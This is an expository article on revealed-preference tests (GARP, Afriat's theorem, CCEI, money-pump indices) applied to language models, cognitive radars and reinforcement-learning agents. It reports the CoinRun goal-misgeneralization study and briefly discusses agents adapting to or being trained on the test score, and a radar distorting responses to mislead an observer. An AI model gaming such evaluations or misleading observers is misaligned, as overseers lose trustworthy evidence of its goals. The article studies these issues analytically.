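# Revealed-preference methods applied to artificial agents: what transfers and what breaks

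## How economists infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference is the inference that an agent prefers what it chose to what it could have chosen instead. In the mid-twentieth century, economists built a theory of the consumer on this inference and devised exact tests of whether any stable set of preferences could explain a list of purchases. The tests use only prices and quantities, not buyers' explanations of their choices, so researchers have been able to run versions of them on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Since about 2019, researchers have also run them on machines, from radars to language models. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and in these tests it is asked to choose between described options.

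Passing the test means only that the agent's choices fit a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the agent chooses as if it sought the highest number. The agent need not calculate those numbers or have any feelings about the options.

### From Samuelson to Varian

Economists of the late nineteenth century often described utility as an amount of satisfaction in the buyer's head, which nobody could measure. Much of the profession had officially abandoned this idea by the 1930s, but Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to rebuild the theory of demand from purchases. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) restates his principle, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. A buyer who chooses bundle x when they could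 have afforded bundle y reveals a preference for x over y, and should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a loop of three, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Houthakker (1950), in *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function*, fixed this with the strong axiom, which rules out loops of any length, and showed that no stricter test of utility maximization exists. With only two goods, the two axioms are equivalent. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock point out in *Transitivity of preferences* that in this case, requiring transitivity (that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) adds no restriction that purchases could violate. This matters for artificial agents because some of the best-known tests on language models use only two goods.

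Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist can observe a buyer's whole demand function, meaning what the buyer would purchase at every possible set of prices, but nobody has such data. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967), Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which some utility function explains them all. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), Varian named this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and gave a fast procedure for checking it. The approach is nonparametric because the economist doesn't have to guess a formula for the utility function.

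### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent makes $T$ purchases. At purchase $t$, it faces a list of prices $p^t$ and buys a bundle $x^t$, a list of quantities. Another bundle $y$ would have cost $p^t \cdot y$ at those prices.

If $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$, the agent could have afforded $y$ but chose $x^t$, which directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $y$. If the inequality is strict, $y$ cost less than $x^t$, and the revealed preference is also strict. A chain of direct preferences, $x^1$ over $x^2$, $x^2$ over $x^3$ and so on, indirectly reveals a preference for the first bundle over the last.

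GARP requires that no such chain form a loop containing a strict step. If an agent reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$, in one step or several, it may therefore buy $x^s$ only when $x^t$ would have cost at least as much. Loops made only of ties do not violate GARP, since the agent may be indifferent between the bundles.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof that any agent maximizing a utility function that rises with quantity satisfies GARP. If $y$ was affordable, then $U(x^t) \ge U(y)$. If $y$ was strictly cheaper, the agent had money left for a slightly larger bundle than $y$, which it would like better than $y$ and which it also passed over; so $U(x^t) > U(y)$. Now follow a forbidden loop all the way round:

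$$U(x^1) \ge U(x^2) \ge \dots \ge U(x^K) > U(x^1)$$

The first bundle would have to be worth more than itself.

That half is easy. Afriat's contribution was the converse: whenever a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, a utility function exists that explains every one of them. The proof goes through a set of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u^t$, and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, such that for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$

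$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

Here $u^t$ stands for the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ for the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. The term $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ is how much more bundle $s$ would have cost than bundle $t$ at occasion $t$'s prices. So if $s$ would have been 2 cheaper, it has to be worse by at least $2\lambda^t$; otherwise the agent should have bought it and spent the change. A computer can look for such numbers by linear programming, a routine calculation. Once it has found them, they yield a utility function directly:

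$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\}$$

This function is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (the utility of a blend of two bundles is at least the same blend of their utilities). Afriat's theorem therefore implies that if an economist already assumes utility maximization, purchases on ordinary budgets can never refute the further assumptions of continuity and concavity. Any utility function also implies completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, because the function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

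### Two agents with 10 to spend

In this example, two goods are for sale on two shopping trips, and each agent spends 10 per trip. On the first trip, the first good costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1. On the second trip, the prices are swapped.

| Agent | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the bundle from the other trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2,1) | (4,2) | 10 | 8 |
| First | (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | 8 |
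| Second | (2,1) | (2,6) | 10 | 14 |
| Second | (1,2) | (6,2) | 10 | 14 |

The first agent buys more of whichever good is more expensive. On the first trip it paid 10 for (4,2) when (2,4) cost 8, and on the second it paid 10 for (2,4) when (4,2) cost 8. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Afriat's inequalities also fail, because they would require $u^2 \le u^1 - 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 2\lambda^2$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -2(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible because $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ must be positive.

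A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, but economists usually want to know how far off an agent was. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a number from 0 to 1 for how nearly a set of budget choices satisfies GARP. To compute it, the tester shrinks every budget to a fraction $e$, so that the agent reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $y$ only if $y$ cost no more than $e$ times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the highest $e$ at which the violations disappear. When $e$ is 0.9, the first agent's budgets shrink from 10 to 9, but the rejected bundles still cost 8, so the violation remains. When $e$ is 0.8, the budgets shrink to 8 and both comparisons become ties. A loop of ties does not violate GARP, so the agent's CCEI is 0.8. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* that a score of 0.95 means some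 utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper; for the first agent, the margin is 20%.

The other score measures the failure by how much money a trader could extract from the agent. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. A trader who knows the first agent's habits buys (2,4) for 8 on the first trip, when the agent wants (4,2), and buys (4,2) for 8 on the second, when the agent wants (2,4). The trader sells the agent the bundle it wants on each trip, for a total of 20. Having spent 16, the trader makes a profit of 4 and ends with the same stock as before. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by the agent's total spending in the cycle to get the money pump index, which here is 4 out of 20, or 0.2. Lanier,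 Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, open with the same example at half the size, in which the agent buys bundles of (2,1) and (1,2) and the trader makes a profit of 2 out of 10.

The two scores agree in this example, at 20%, but they can differ, because the CCEI depends only on the weakest link in a loop, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links. Suppose the agent buys (4,2) for 10 at prices (2,1), when (3,4) would also have cost 10, and later buys (3,4) for 11 at prices (1,2), when (4,2) would have cost 8. GARP fails, because the second comparison is strict. But shrinking the first budget even slightly removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1, a perfect score, while the trader still makes 3 out of the 21 the agent spends. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which the CCEI is 1 and the money pump index is arbitrarily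 close to 1. A tester who sets the prices can easily avoid such false perfect scores. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that if the tester draws prices at random and the agent always spends its whole budget, then with probability one a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds.

An agent can satisfy GARP and still leave a trader a profit. For example, an agent might spend 10 on (4,2) at prices (2,1) and later, with only 5 to spend, buy (1,2) at prices (1,2). It could not afford (4,2) the second time, so its choices do not violate GARP. Yet a trader who buys each bundle at the other occasion's prices pays 8 for (4,2) and 4 for (1,2), and sells both to the agent for 15. Lanier and colleagues count this kind of profit too, because the agent could have bought the same goods for less by swapping the order of its purchases. The narrower money pump index, which covers only loops that violate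 GARP, is the one that bears on whether preferences are consistent.

The second agent in the table passes. Neither of its bundles was affordable when it bought the other, so its choices reveal no preference between them in either direction. Afriat's inequalities have an easy solution, $u^1 = u^2 = 0$ and $\lambda^1 = \lambda^2 = 1$, and the formula above gives

$$U(x) = \min\{2x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + 2x_2\} - 10$$

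At the first prices, (2,6) has a utility of 0, and no bundle that costs 10 or less has a higher utility. The same is true of (6,2) at the second prices. Many other utility functions would fit these two purchases equally well.

### Whether a random agent would have passed

The second agent's pass is weak evidence because almost any set of choices would have passed. A test's power is the chance that it would catch an agent that chooses at random. Demuynck and Hjertstrand trace the standard benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 described consumers who pick at random among the bundles that use up their budget. They credit Stephen Bronars with turning this idea into a measure in 1987. The tester simulates many of these random consumers on the same budgets and counts how often they violate GARP.

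The test's power for the two trips above can be calculated without simulation. The two budget lines cross where the agent buys 10/3 of each good. A bundle on the first line is affordable on the second trip only if it contains at least 10/3 of the first good, which is true of one third of the line. By symmetry, one third of the second line is affordable on the first trip. A random agent violates GARP only when both of its choices fall in these segments, which happens one time in nine, so the test's power is 11%.

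The chance that random choices violate GARP rises quickly as more budgets cross each other. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), gave schoolchildren and students 11 menus of crisps and juice and ran 10,000 simulated random choosers through the same menus. The random choosers averaged 8.9 violations and a CCEI of 0.65. When the simulated choosers instead picked each option as often as the real participants had, the average CCEI rose to 0.75, and 2% of the choosers had no violations. A respectable-looking score of 0.75 can therefore come from random choices that favour popular bundles, and a benchmark that ignores this will overstate how much more consistent an agent is than chance.

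Predictive success, a simple measure that combines pass rate and power, is the pass rate minus the rate at which random agents pass. It ranges from −1 to 1. If 90% of agents passed the two-trip test, predictive success would be 0.90 minus 0.89, or about 0.01. Tests on household spending have often been too easy to pass, because market prices move too little for the budget lines to cross much. Researchers testing machines can avoid this problem more easily because, as Andrews points out, synthetic budget problems and a language model's answers to them cost very little to produce in large numbers.

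### When the same question gets different answers

GARP assumes that every choice reflects the agent's preferences without error. But many agents, including people, answer the same question differently on different days, and a single inconsistent choice can create a preference cycle that violates GARP. A random utility model allows for this inconsistency by adding random noise to each option's fixed utility, so the agent chooses the better option more often but not always. The two standard versions differ only in the distribution of the noise.

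The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed bell-shaped (normal) noise in 1927. If the noise on A and on B is independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The version that carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, from 1952, uses the logistic curve:

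$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

When two options have equal utility, both models give each a 50% chance of being chosen. When the utilities differ by 1, the chance of choosing the higher-utility option is 73% under Bradley-Terry and 76% under Thurstone with both standard deviations set to 1. The two curves are so similar that the choice between them rarely matters much, except when the utility gap is very large.

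The tester records many choices and uses a computer to search for the utilities that make those choices most probable, called fitted utilities. The formulas use only the differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every fitted utility doesn't change the predicted choices, and a fitted utility alone can't show whether an agent likes an option or merely dislikes the others more. Fitted utilities are measured relative to the noise in the agent's choices, so an agent with the same tastes and half the noise gets fitted utilities twice as far apart.

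The Bradley-Terry model makes predictions that can fail. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the fitted utility gaps add up to 2, and the agent should pick A over C 88% of the time. But the fitting procedure returns utilities for any agent, even one with cyclic preferences. If an agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its best-fitting utilities are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each choice even though the agent always chooses the same way. Fitted utilities are therefore not evidence of coherent preferences until someone has checked how well they predict the agent's choices, preferably choices left out of the fitting.

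Demuynck and Hjertstrand mention a second reading of these models. The choices may come from a population whose members each have fixed tastes, with a member drawn at random for each observation, rather than from one agent whose tastes fluctuate. Choice frequencies for pairs of options are the same under both readings. The second reading is hard to dismiss for a language model, because it learns from text by a great many people.

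A language model makes its choice by writing. The tester gives it a prompt that describes the situation and the options. The program splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, scores every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\text{temperature}}$. It then samples one token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The tester can often set the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at 0 the program always takes that token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Chen and colleagues ran their main test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, at 0 and repeated it at 0.5 and 1. In a forced choice, where the agent must name one of the listed options, the whole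 answer may be the token "A" or the token "B". The odds between them are then exactly the Bradley-Terry odds, with the scores divided by temperature in place of utilities. This match doesn't show that the scores measure preferences, because they belong to letters in one particular prompt, and a habit of answering "A" raises the score of "A" just as a preference for the option behind it does. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final token then depends on what that reasoning contained.

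### Seven assumptions

The mathematics above is sound for any list of choices. Inferring an agent's preferences from that list requires seven further assumptions. Economists can make most of them about a shopper with little thought, but they need to check each one when the agent is a machine.

1. One chooser makes all the choices. Suppose a couple share the shopping, and the one who loves the first good happens to go on the day it is dear, and the other on the day the second good is. Neither has contradicted anything, yet their joint record is the failing example above. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household data frequently reject the model of a household as a single agent, and that economists have moved to models in which each member has a separate utility function. For language models Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only inside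 it, since it is unclear why a model told to play two different characters should want the same things in both.

2. The chooser's preferences stay fixed. If tastes change between two purchases, a loop is no sign of inconsistency. Harbaugh and colleagues dealt with this by collecting all 11 choices in one sitting and then handing over the bundle from one menu. A language model can change more abruptly than a child. Fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a finished model towards chosen behaviour, may leave the name the same and the choices different.

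3. The tester knows the menu and its limits. Had the first agent been unable to carry more than three units of the first good on its second trip, (4,2) would not have been on offer that day, and the violation would vanish. Wrong prices do similar damage. In the supermarket records that Echenique and colleagues used, the shelf price was not always the price the customer paid, and they could not rule out that errors of this kind accounted for the violations they found.

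4. The chooser wants more of something. An agent indifferent between all bundles could produce any record at all, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, so without this assumption there is nothing to test. Short menus need a stronger form of it. Let an agent pick (3,2) from a menu that includes (2,4), and (2,3) from a menu that includes (4,2). These choices conflict only if any increase in either good, with no less of the other, makes a bundle strictly better. Where the options are sentences describing events, nothing may count as "more", and the tester has to fall back on comparing pairs and looking for failures of transitivity.

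5. Wording and order do not matter. The theory identifies a budget with the set of bundles it can buy, however the tester describes it. Chen and colleagues changed "1 point = X units of commodity" to "Y points = 1 unit of commodity", which leaves every budget as it was, and the consistency of GPT-3.5's choices dropped significantly. Harbaugh and colleagues found no significant effect when they showed the menus to people in four different orders.

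6. The choice has consequences for the chooser. The children went home with real crisps and juice, and the experimenters displayed enough of both to make the promise believable. GPT-3.5 allocated points between meat and tomatoes and received neither. One can compute GARP for such answers all the same. What a pass then establishes is that the model follows a consistent rule in answering questions about food, and it takes a further argument to get from there to a preference about food.

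7. The chooser does not adapt to the tester. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as their adult comparison group, and had to give them up. These participants recognized the test, and said afterwards that their main concern had been to avoid embarrassing violations, with the snacks they liked coming second. Most of them spent the whole budget on one good, knowing that this would get them through. A language model may have read the same literature. Its developers may also aim at the score directly: Andrews proposes using the shortfall of the CCEI from 1 as a penalty during training, and a model trained that way could score well on similar budgets whatever its preferences were before.

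## Testing whether a radar is maximizing a utility function

The seven assumptions are easiest to defend when engineers have built the chooser to maximize something under a limit, as they have with cognitive radars. A conventional radar follows a fixed routine, whereas a cognitive radar keeps adjusting the shape of its pulses, the direction of its beam and the time it spends on each target based on what it has just measured. Since about 2019, Vikram Krishnamurthy, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, and several co-authors have studied whether an observer who can pick up such a radar's emissions but knows nothing about its software can tell if it is maximizing a utility function, and work out which one.

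### From probes and responses to prices and bundles

In the main study, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, the observer flies a drone that the radar is tracking. Time is divided into epochs. Within an epoch, the drone keeps to one style of manoeuvring and the radar keeps to one waveform (the shape of its pulses) while it takes many noisy measurements. In the next epoch the drone changes its style, and the radar changes its waveform in reply. Each epoch gives the observer one probe and one response, which correspond to the prices and the bundle from one shopping trip:

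1. The probe plays the part of the prices. It is a list of positive numbers, $\alpha_t$, that measure how strongly the drone's motion fluctuates in each of several components during epoch $t$. (Formally, they are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the drone's random accelerations.)
2. The response plays the part of the bundle. It is a list, $\beta_t$, of the precision with which the radar measures each component, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the measurement error.
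3. The radar's limited resources play the part of the budget. The radar can choose any response $\beta$ for which $\alpha_t \cdot \beta \le 1$.

In every epoch, a radar that maximizes utility picks the response within its budget that has the highest $U(\beta)$. For example, suppose its utility is the product of two precisions, its budget is 1, and the probe is (0.5, 1). The radar uses half its budget on each component and responds with (1, 0.5). If the drone doubles the probe's first component to make it (1, 1), the response becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the radar uses its whole budget, the observer doesn't need to know the budget in advance and can calculate it from the probe and response.

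In a second version, the radar divides its beam among several drones. The quantities are the shares of time it spends on each drone, which the drones estimate with onboard detectors. The price of a drone is the precision with which the radar can already predict that drone's movements, and the budget caps the average precision across the drones.

### Where the linear budget comes from

Measuring more precisely makes a radar easier for an enemy to detect or leaves it less power for other targets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that these drawbacks add up linearly. Each price is proportional to the signal power in one component, and each quantity is the inverse of the noise power, so $\alpha_t \cdot \beta$ measures the signal-to-noise ratio, which the radar's resources limit.

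They connect this ceiling to the Kalman filter, a standard tracking procedure that combines a prediction of the target's movement with each new measurement. After many measurements, the filter's uncertainty settles at a level that depends only on the probe, the response and the model of the target's motion. In the simplest case, a single component that drifts at random, the variance $\Sigma$ of the filter's predictions settles at

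$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 4\alpha/\beta}\right)$$

Raising $\beta$ lowers $\Sigma$, so for any given probe, a ceiling on $\alpha\beta$ also limits the tracker's precision, $1/\Sigma$. When $\alpha\beta$ is 1, that precision is about $0.62/\alpha$.

The paper's general lemma is that the linear budget implies some upper limit on tracking precision. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, calls the two conditions equivalent, which is too strong. In the formula above, the limit changes with the probe, from 6.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 to 0.56 when $\alpha$ is 1.1. If the tracker had a separate limit for each component, it could reach them all at once, without giving up precision in one to gain it in another. The trade-off in the linear budget comes from assuming that all components draw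 on the same limited power. That is plausible for a radar, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of the filter alone.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give a version that depends less on this assumption. In it, the radar saves effort by accepting as much measurement noise as it can while keeping its tracking error below a fixed limit. The budget is now a curve that comes directly from the filter's equations. A 2009 theorem by Forges and Minelli extends Afriat's test to such budgets, but the reconstructed utility function may no longer be concave.

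### Reconstructing the radar's utility

Since the radar spends its whole budget, $\alpha_t \cdot \beta_t = 1$ in every epoch, and Afriat's inequalities take a simple form. The observer looks for numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of epochs $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,(\alpha_t \cdot \beta_s - 1)$$

With 50 epochs, that makes 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, still a small problem for a computer. As with a shopper, any solution gives a utility function that explains all the choices:

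$$U(\beta) = \min_t \left\{ u_t + \lambda_t\,(\alpha_t \cdot \beta - 1) \right\}$$

This function is ordinal, which means that if $U$ explains the data, so does any other function that ranks responses the same way. The observer therefore can't learn how much more utility the radar gets from one response than from another. The test can also return a concave function for a radar whose programmed utility is not concave. For example, the product $\beta(1)\beta(2)$ is not concave, but its square root is concave and ranks every response identically. The data only partly determine even the ranking, because many rankings can fit a finite list of responses.

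Krishnamurthy therefore recommends keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit the data. The observer can still predict that the radar's response to a new probe will be one that uses up the budget and keeps the enlarged record consistent with GARP. More informative earlier probes narrow the set of such responses.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the method on simulated radars, using 50 probes with two components, each drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.1. One radar maximized the product of its two precisions, another their sum, and a third $\sqrt{\beta(1)}\,\beta(2)$. All three passed, as any exact maximizer must. A radar with random responses failed with high probability, so passing was informative. The second radar put its whole budget into the component with the lower probe value, as far as it could, which is how a radar maximizing a sum should behave. Its reconstructed utility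 function had straight contours, as a sum should.

### Testing noisy responses

Observers measure a radar's emissions imperfectly, and a small error can make consistent responses appear to violate GARP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a statistical one. A Type-I error is concluding that a radar isn't maximizing a utility function when it is, and a Type-II error is concluding that it is when it isn't. For a radar that responds at random, the probability of a Type-II error is 1 minus the test's power.

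Write $\bar\beta_t = \beta_t + \varepsilon_t$ for the measured response, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The observer first finds the smallest slack $\Phi \ge 0$ that makes the inequalities solvable:

$$u_s - u_t - \lambda_t\,\alpha_t \cdot (\bar\beta_s - \bar\beta_t) \le \lambda_t \Phi$$

Call this smallest value $\Phi^*$. The next step is to work out how much slack the noise alone could require. The largest distortion it can cause in any comparison is

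$$M = \max_{s \ne t}\; \alpha_t \cdot (\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_s)$$

The observer doesn't know the actual errors but knows their distribution, so it can simulate $M$ many times. If $M$ exceeds $\Phi^*$ in more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the simulations, say 5%, the observer accepts that the radar is maximizing utility.

This procedure keeps the probability of a Type-I error at or below $\gamma$. If the radar is a true maximizer, its exact responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities, and a slack of $M$ is enough to absorb the errors. So $\Phi^*$ can't be larger than $M$, and the observer wrongly rejects the hypothesis of maximization only when $M$ falls in the top $\gamma$ of its distribution. The paper's theorem also includes the converse, that a slack no larger than $M$ implies a true maximizer. This can't be right in general, because errors can make an inconsistent record look consistent.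 The Type-I guarantee doesn't depend on the converse, but it also doesn't bound the probability of a Type-II error.

In simulations, a radar divided its beam time among three drones over 20 epochs, and the observer measured each drone's share with normally distributed error. When the error was small, the test easily distinguished a utility maximizer from a radar that divided its time at random. When the standard deviation of the error reached 0.1, the two radars produced almost identical test scores.

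### Choosing better probes

An economist usually can't choose market prices, but the drone's operator can. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose prices to reduce Type-II errors. With three drones and 20 epochs, there are 60 prices to set. Their algorithm nudges each of the 60 up or down at random, estimates the Type-II error rate, and estimates it again with every nudge reversed. It then moves the prices in the direction with the lower estimated rate. Each round needs only two estimates, however many prices there are.

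They ran 200 rounds with $\gamma$ at 0.05 and the standard deviation of the error at 0.1, the level at which random probes had been useless. The estimated probability of a Type-II error fell from 1 to about 0.2, so the better probes raised the test's power from zero to about 80% without loosening the limit on Type-I errors.

That figure applies to one kind of non-maximizer. The simulated radar had a utility function in every epoch, but the weights it gave the three drones changed randomly between epochs. The probes were good at detecting these unstable preferences, but might do worse against a radar that follows a fixed rule unrelated to utility.

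### What inverse reinforcement learning takes for granted

In machine learning, inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. In the classical version (Ng and Russell, 2000), an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the analyst searches for rewards under which its observed behaviour is at least as good as every alternative. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, objects that this assumes the agent has a reward to maximize. The search always succeeds, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good. Afriat's inequalities exclude that solution by requiring a utility function that rises with quantity, so an agent's behaviour can fail to satisfy them.

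The 2025 monograph adds two differences from classical inverse reinforcement learning. The radar's observer chooses the probes instead of watching passively, and the radar's response can vary continuously instead of coming from a finite list of actions. Classical inverse reinforcement learning, however, covers agents whose actions change which situations they face later, whereas the basic Afriat test treats every epoch as a separate choice. Krishnamurthy's description of the classical approach as "a trivial case" of revealed preference therefore understates its scope.

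### Why the test suits a radar

Radar designers give the system an objective and limited power and time to pursue it, whereas economists can only assume that shoppers pursue an objective within a budget. Every gain in precision also improves tracking, so it is reasonable to assume that more is better, and the choice of waveform affects whether the radar keeps track of the target. Passing the test therefore supports the fairly concrete conclusion that the radar is trading off precision as its designers intended, and the reconstructed utility helps predict what it will do next.

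The test can still give the wrong result. A radar that switched missions halfway through could fail it even while optimizing perfectly in each half. A radar built to anticipate such a test can also distort its responses to mislead the observer. These experiments used only simulated radars, whose responses the researchers generated from the same model that the test assumes.

### Several radars at once

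Later papers apply the method to groups, where it is less well justified. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) asks whether several radars tracking one target are coordinating. Radars count as coordinating if they divide a shared supply of power so that none could increase its own utility without reducing another's. The test looks for a solution to Afriat's inequalities for each radar, using the same prices for all.

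But these inequalities don't link one radar to another. Radars that never communicated and each had a fixed allowance of power would also pass if each maximized its own utility. Because they all face the same prices, their separate choices already meet the definition of coordination. A pass is therefore evidence that each radar is optimizing, but the observer needs other evidence to show that they are working together.

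The noisy version in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) doesn't settle the matter, because its simulations compare coordinating radars only with radars that respond at random. With three radars, 10 probes and 500 simulated samples of noise, the coordinating group consistently scored higher. Oddly, its score fell to zero as the noise disappeared, which would lead the observer to reject coordination when the measurements were best. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that the distribution of $M$ narrows faster than $\Phi^*$ shrinks. But for exact maximizers $\Phi^*$ can never exceed $M$, so a small numerical error in the simulation or the solver seems a more likely cause.

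*Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reverses the roles. The radar is now the observer, its signal sets the prices, and the bundles are the manoeuvres of a group of drones trying to stay hard to detect. The budget is supposed to be a limit on how precisely the radar can track the group. But in a Kalman filter, a target that manoeuvres more erratically is harder to track, so a limit on precision would set a minimum on how much the drones manoeuvre, whereas the budget in the tutorial sets a maximum. The radar can still solve the inequalities, but the solution is weak evidence about the drones' objectives unless the budget matches a limit they really face.

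## A game-playing agent whose choices fit several goals

Choices that fit one utility function usually fit many, and functions that fit everything an agent has done so far can predict different choices next. The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

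The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The researchers could not have learned from the training record which goal the agent was pursuing. Let $R$ be the reward for touching the coin, and let $R'$ be a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the coin was always at that end, so every run earned the same under both rewards. Any policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that was best for one was therefore best for the other, and another million levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. Economists face the same problem when the budget lines in their shopping data never cross.

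In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. With the coin moved, their trained agent still got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This is weak evidence of a preference for coins, because a crude program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, since it often lies on the way. The 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

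The choices that fit "go right" also fit other goals, such as "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished these two by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Those estimates would suggest the goal "go to the wall" rather than the "go right" that fits the agent's choices.

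### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward that makes a given policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward is a number for each step from one state to the next, and the agent maximizes the expected total, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

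Since a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it only chooses among rewards that already fit and adds no evidence. On the CoinRun training levels, $R$ and $R'$ separate the agent's policy from every alternative by the same margin, so the rule cannot choose between them.

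Some of the ambiguity has an exact form. In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada proved, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the best policy stays the same if one gives every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs. If the final state has a potential of zero, they sum to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The only other change that always leaves the optimal behavior unchanged is multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which is familiar from utility theory.

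Suppose an agent in a hall can go straight to the exit or go through a side room first. $\gamma$ is 0.5, the side room has a potential of 20, and everything else has a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to exit | 3 | 3 |
| Hall to side room | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| Side room to exit | 8 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Total, straight to exit | 3 | 3 |
| Total, through the side room | 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 |

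Both rewards send the agent through the side room. Under the first, it enters for the reward that comes later, and under the second, it gains by entering and loses by leaving. Suppose the side door is changed to open directly onto the exit. If the rewards are attached to actions, the first agent compares 3 with 0 and ignores the side door, while the second compares 3 with 10 and takes it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that rewards with identical predictions in one environment can have different ones in another. If the 10 were instead attached to arriving in the side room, neither agent could collect it after the change, and both rewards would still lead to the same choice.

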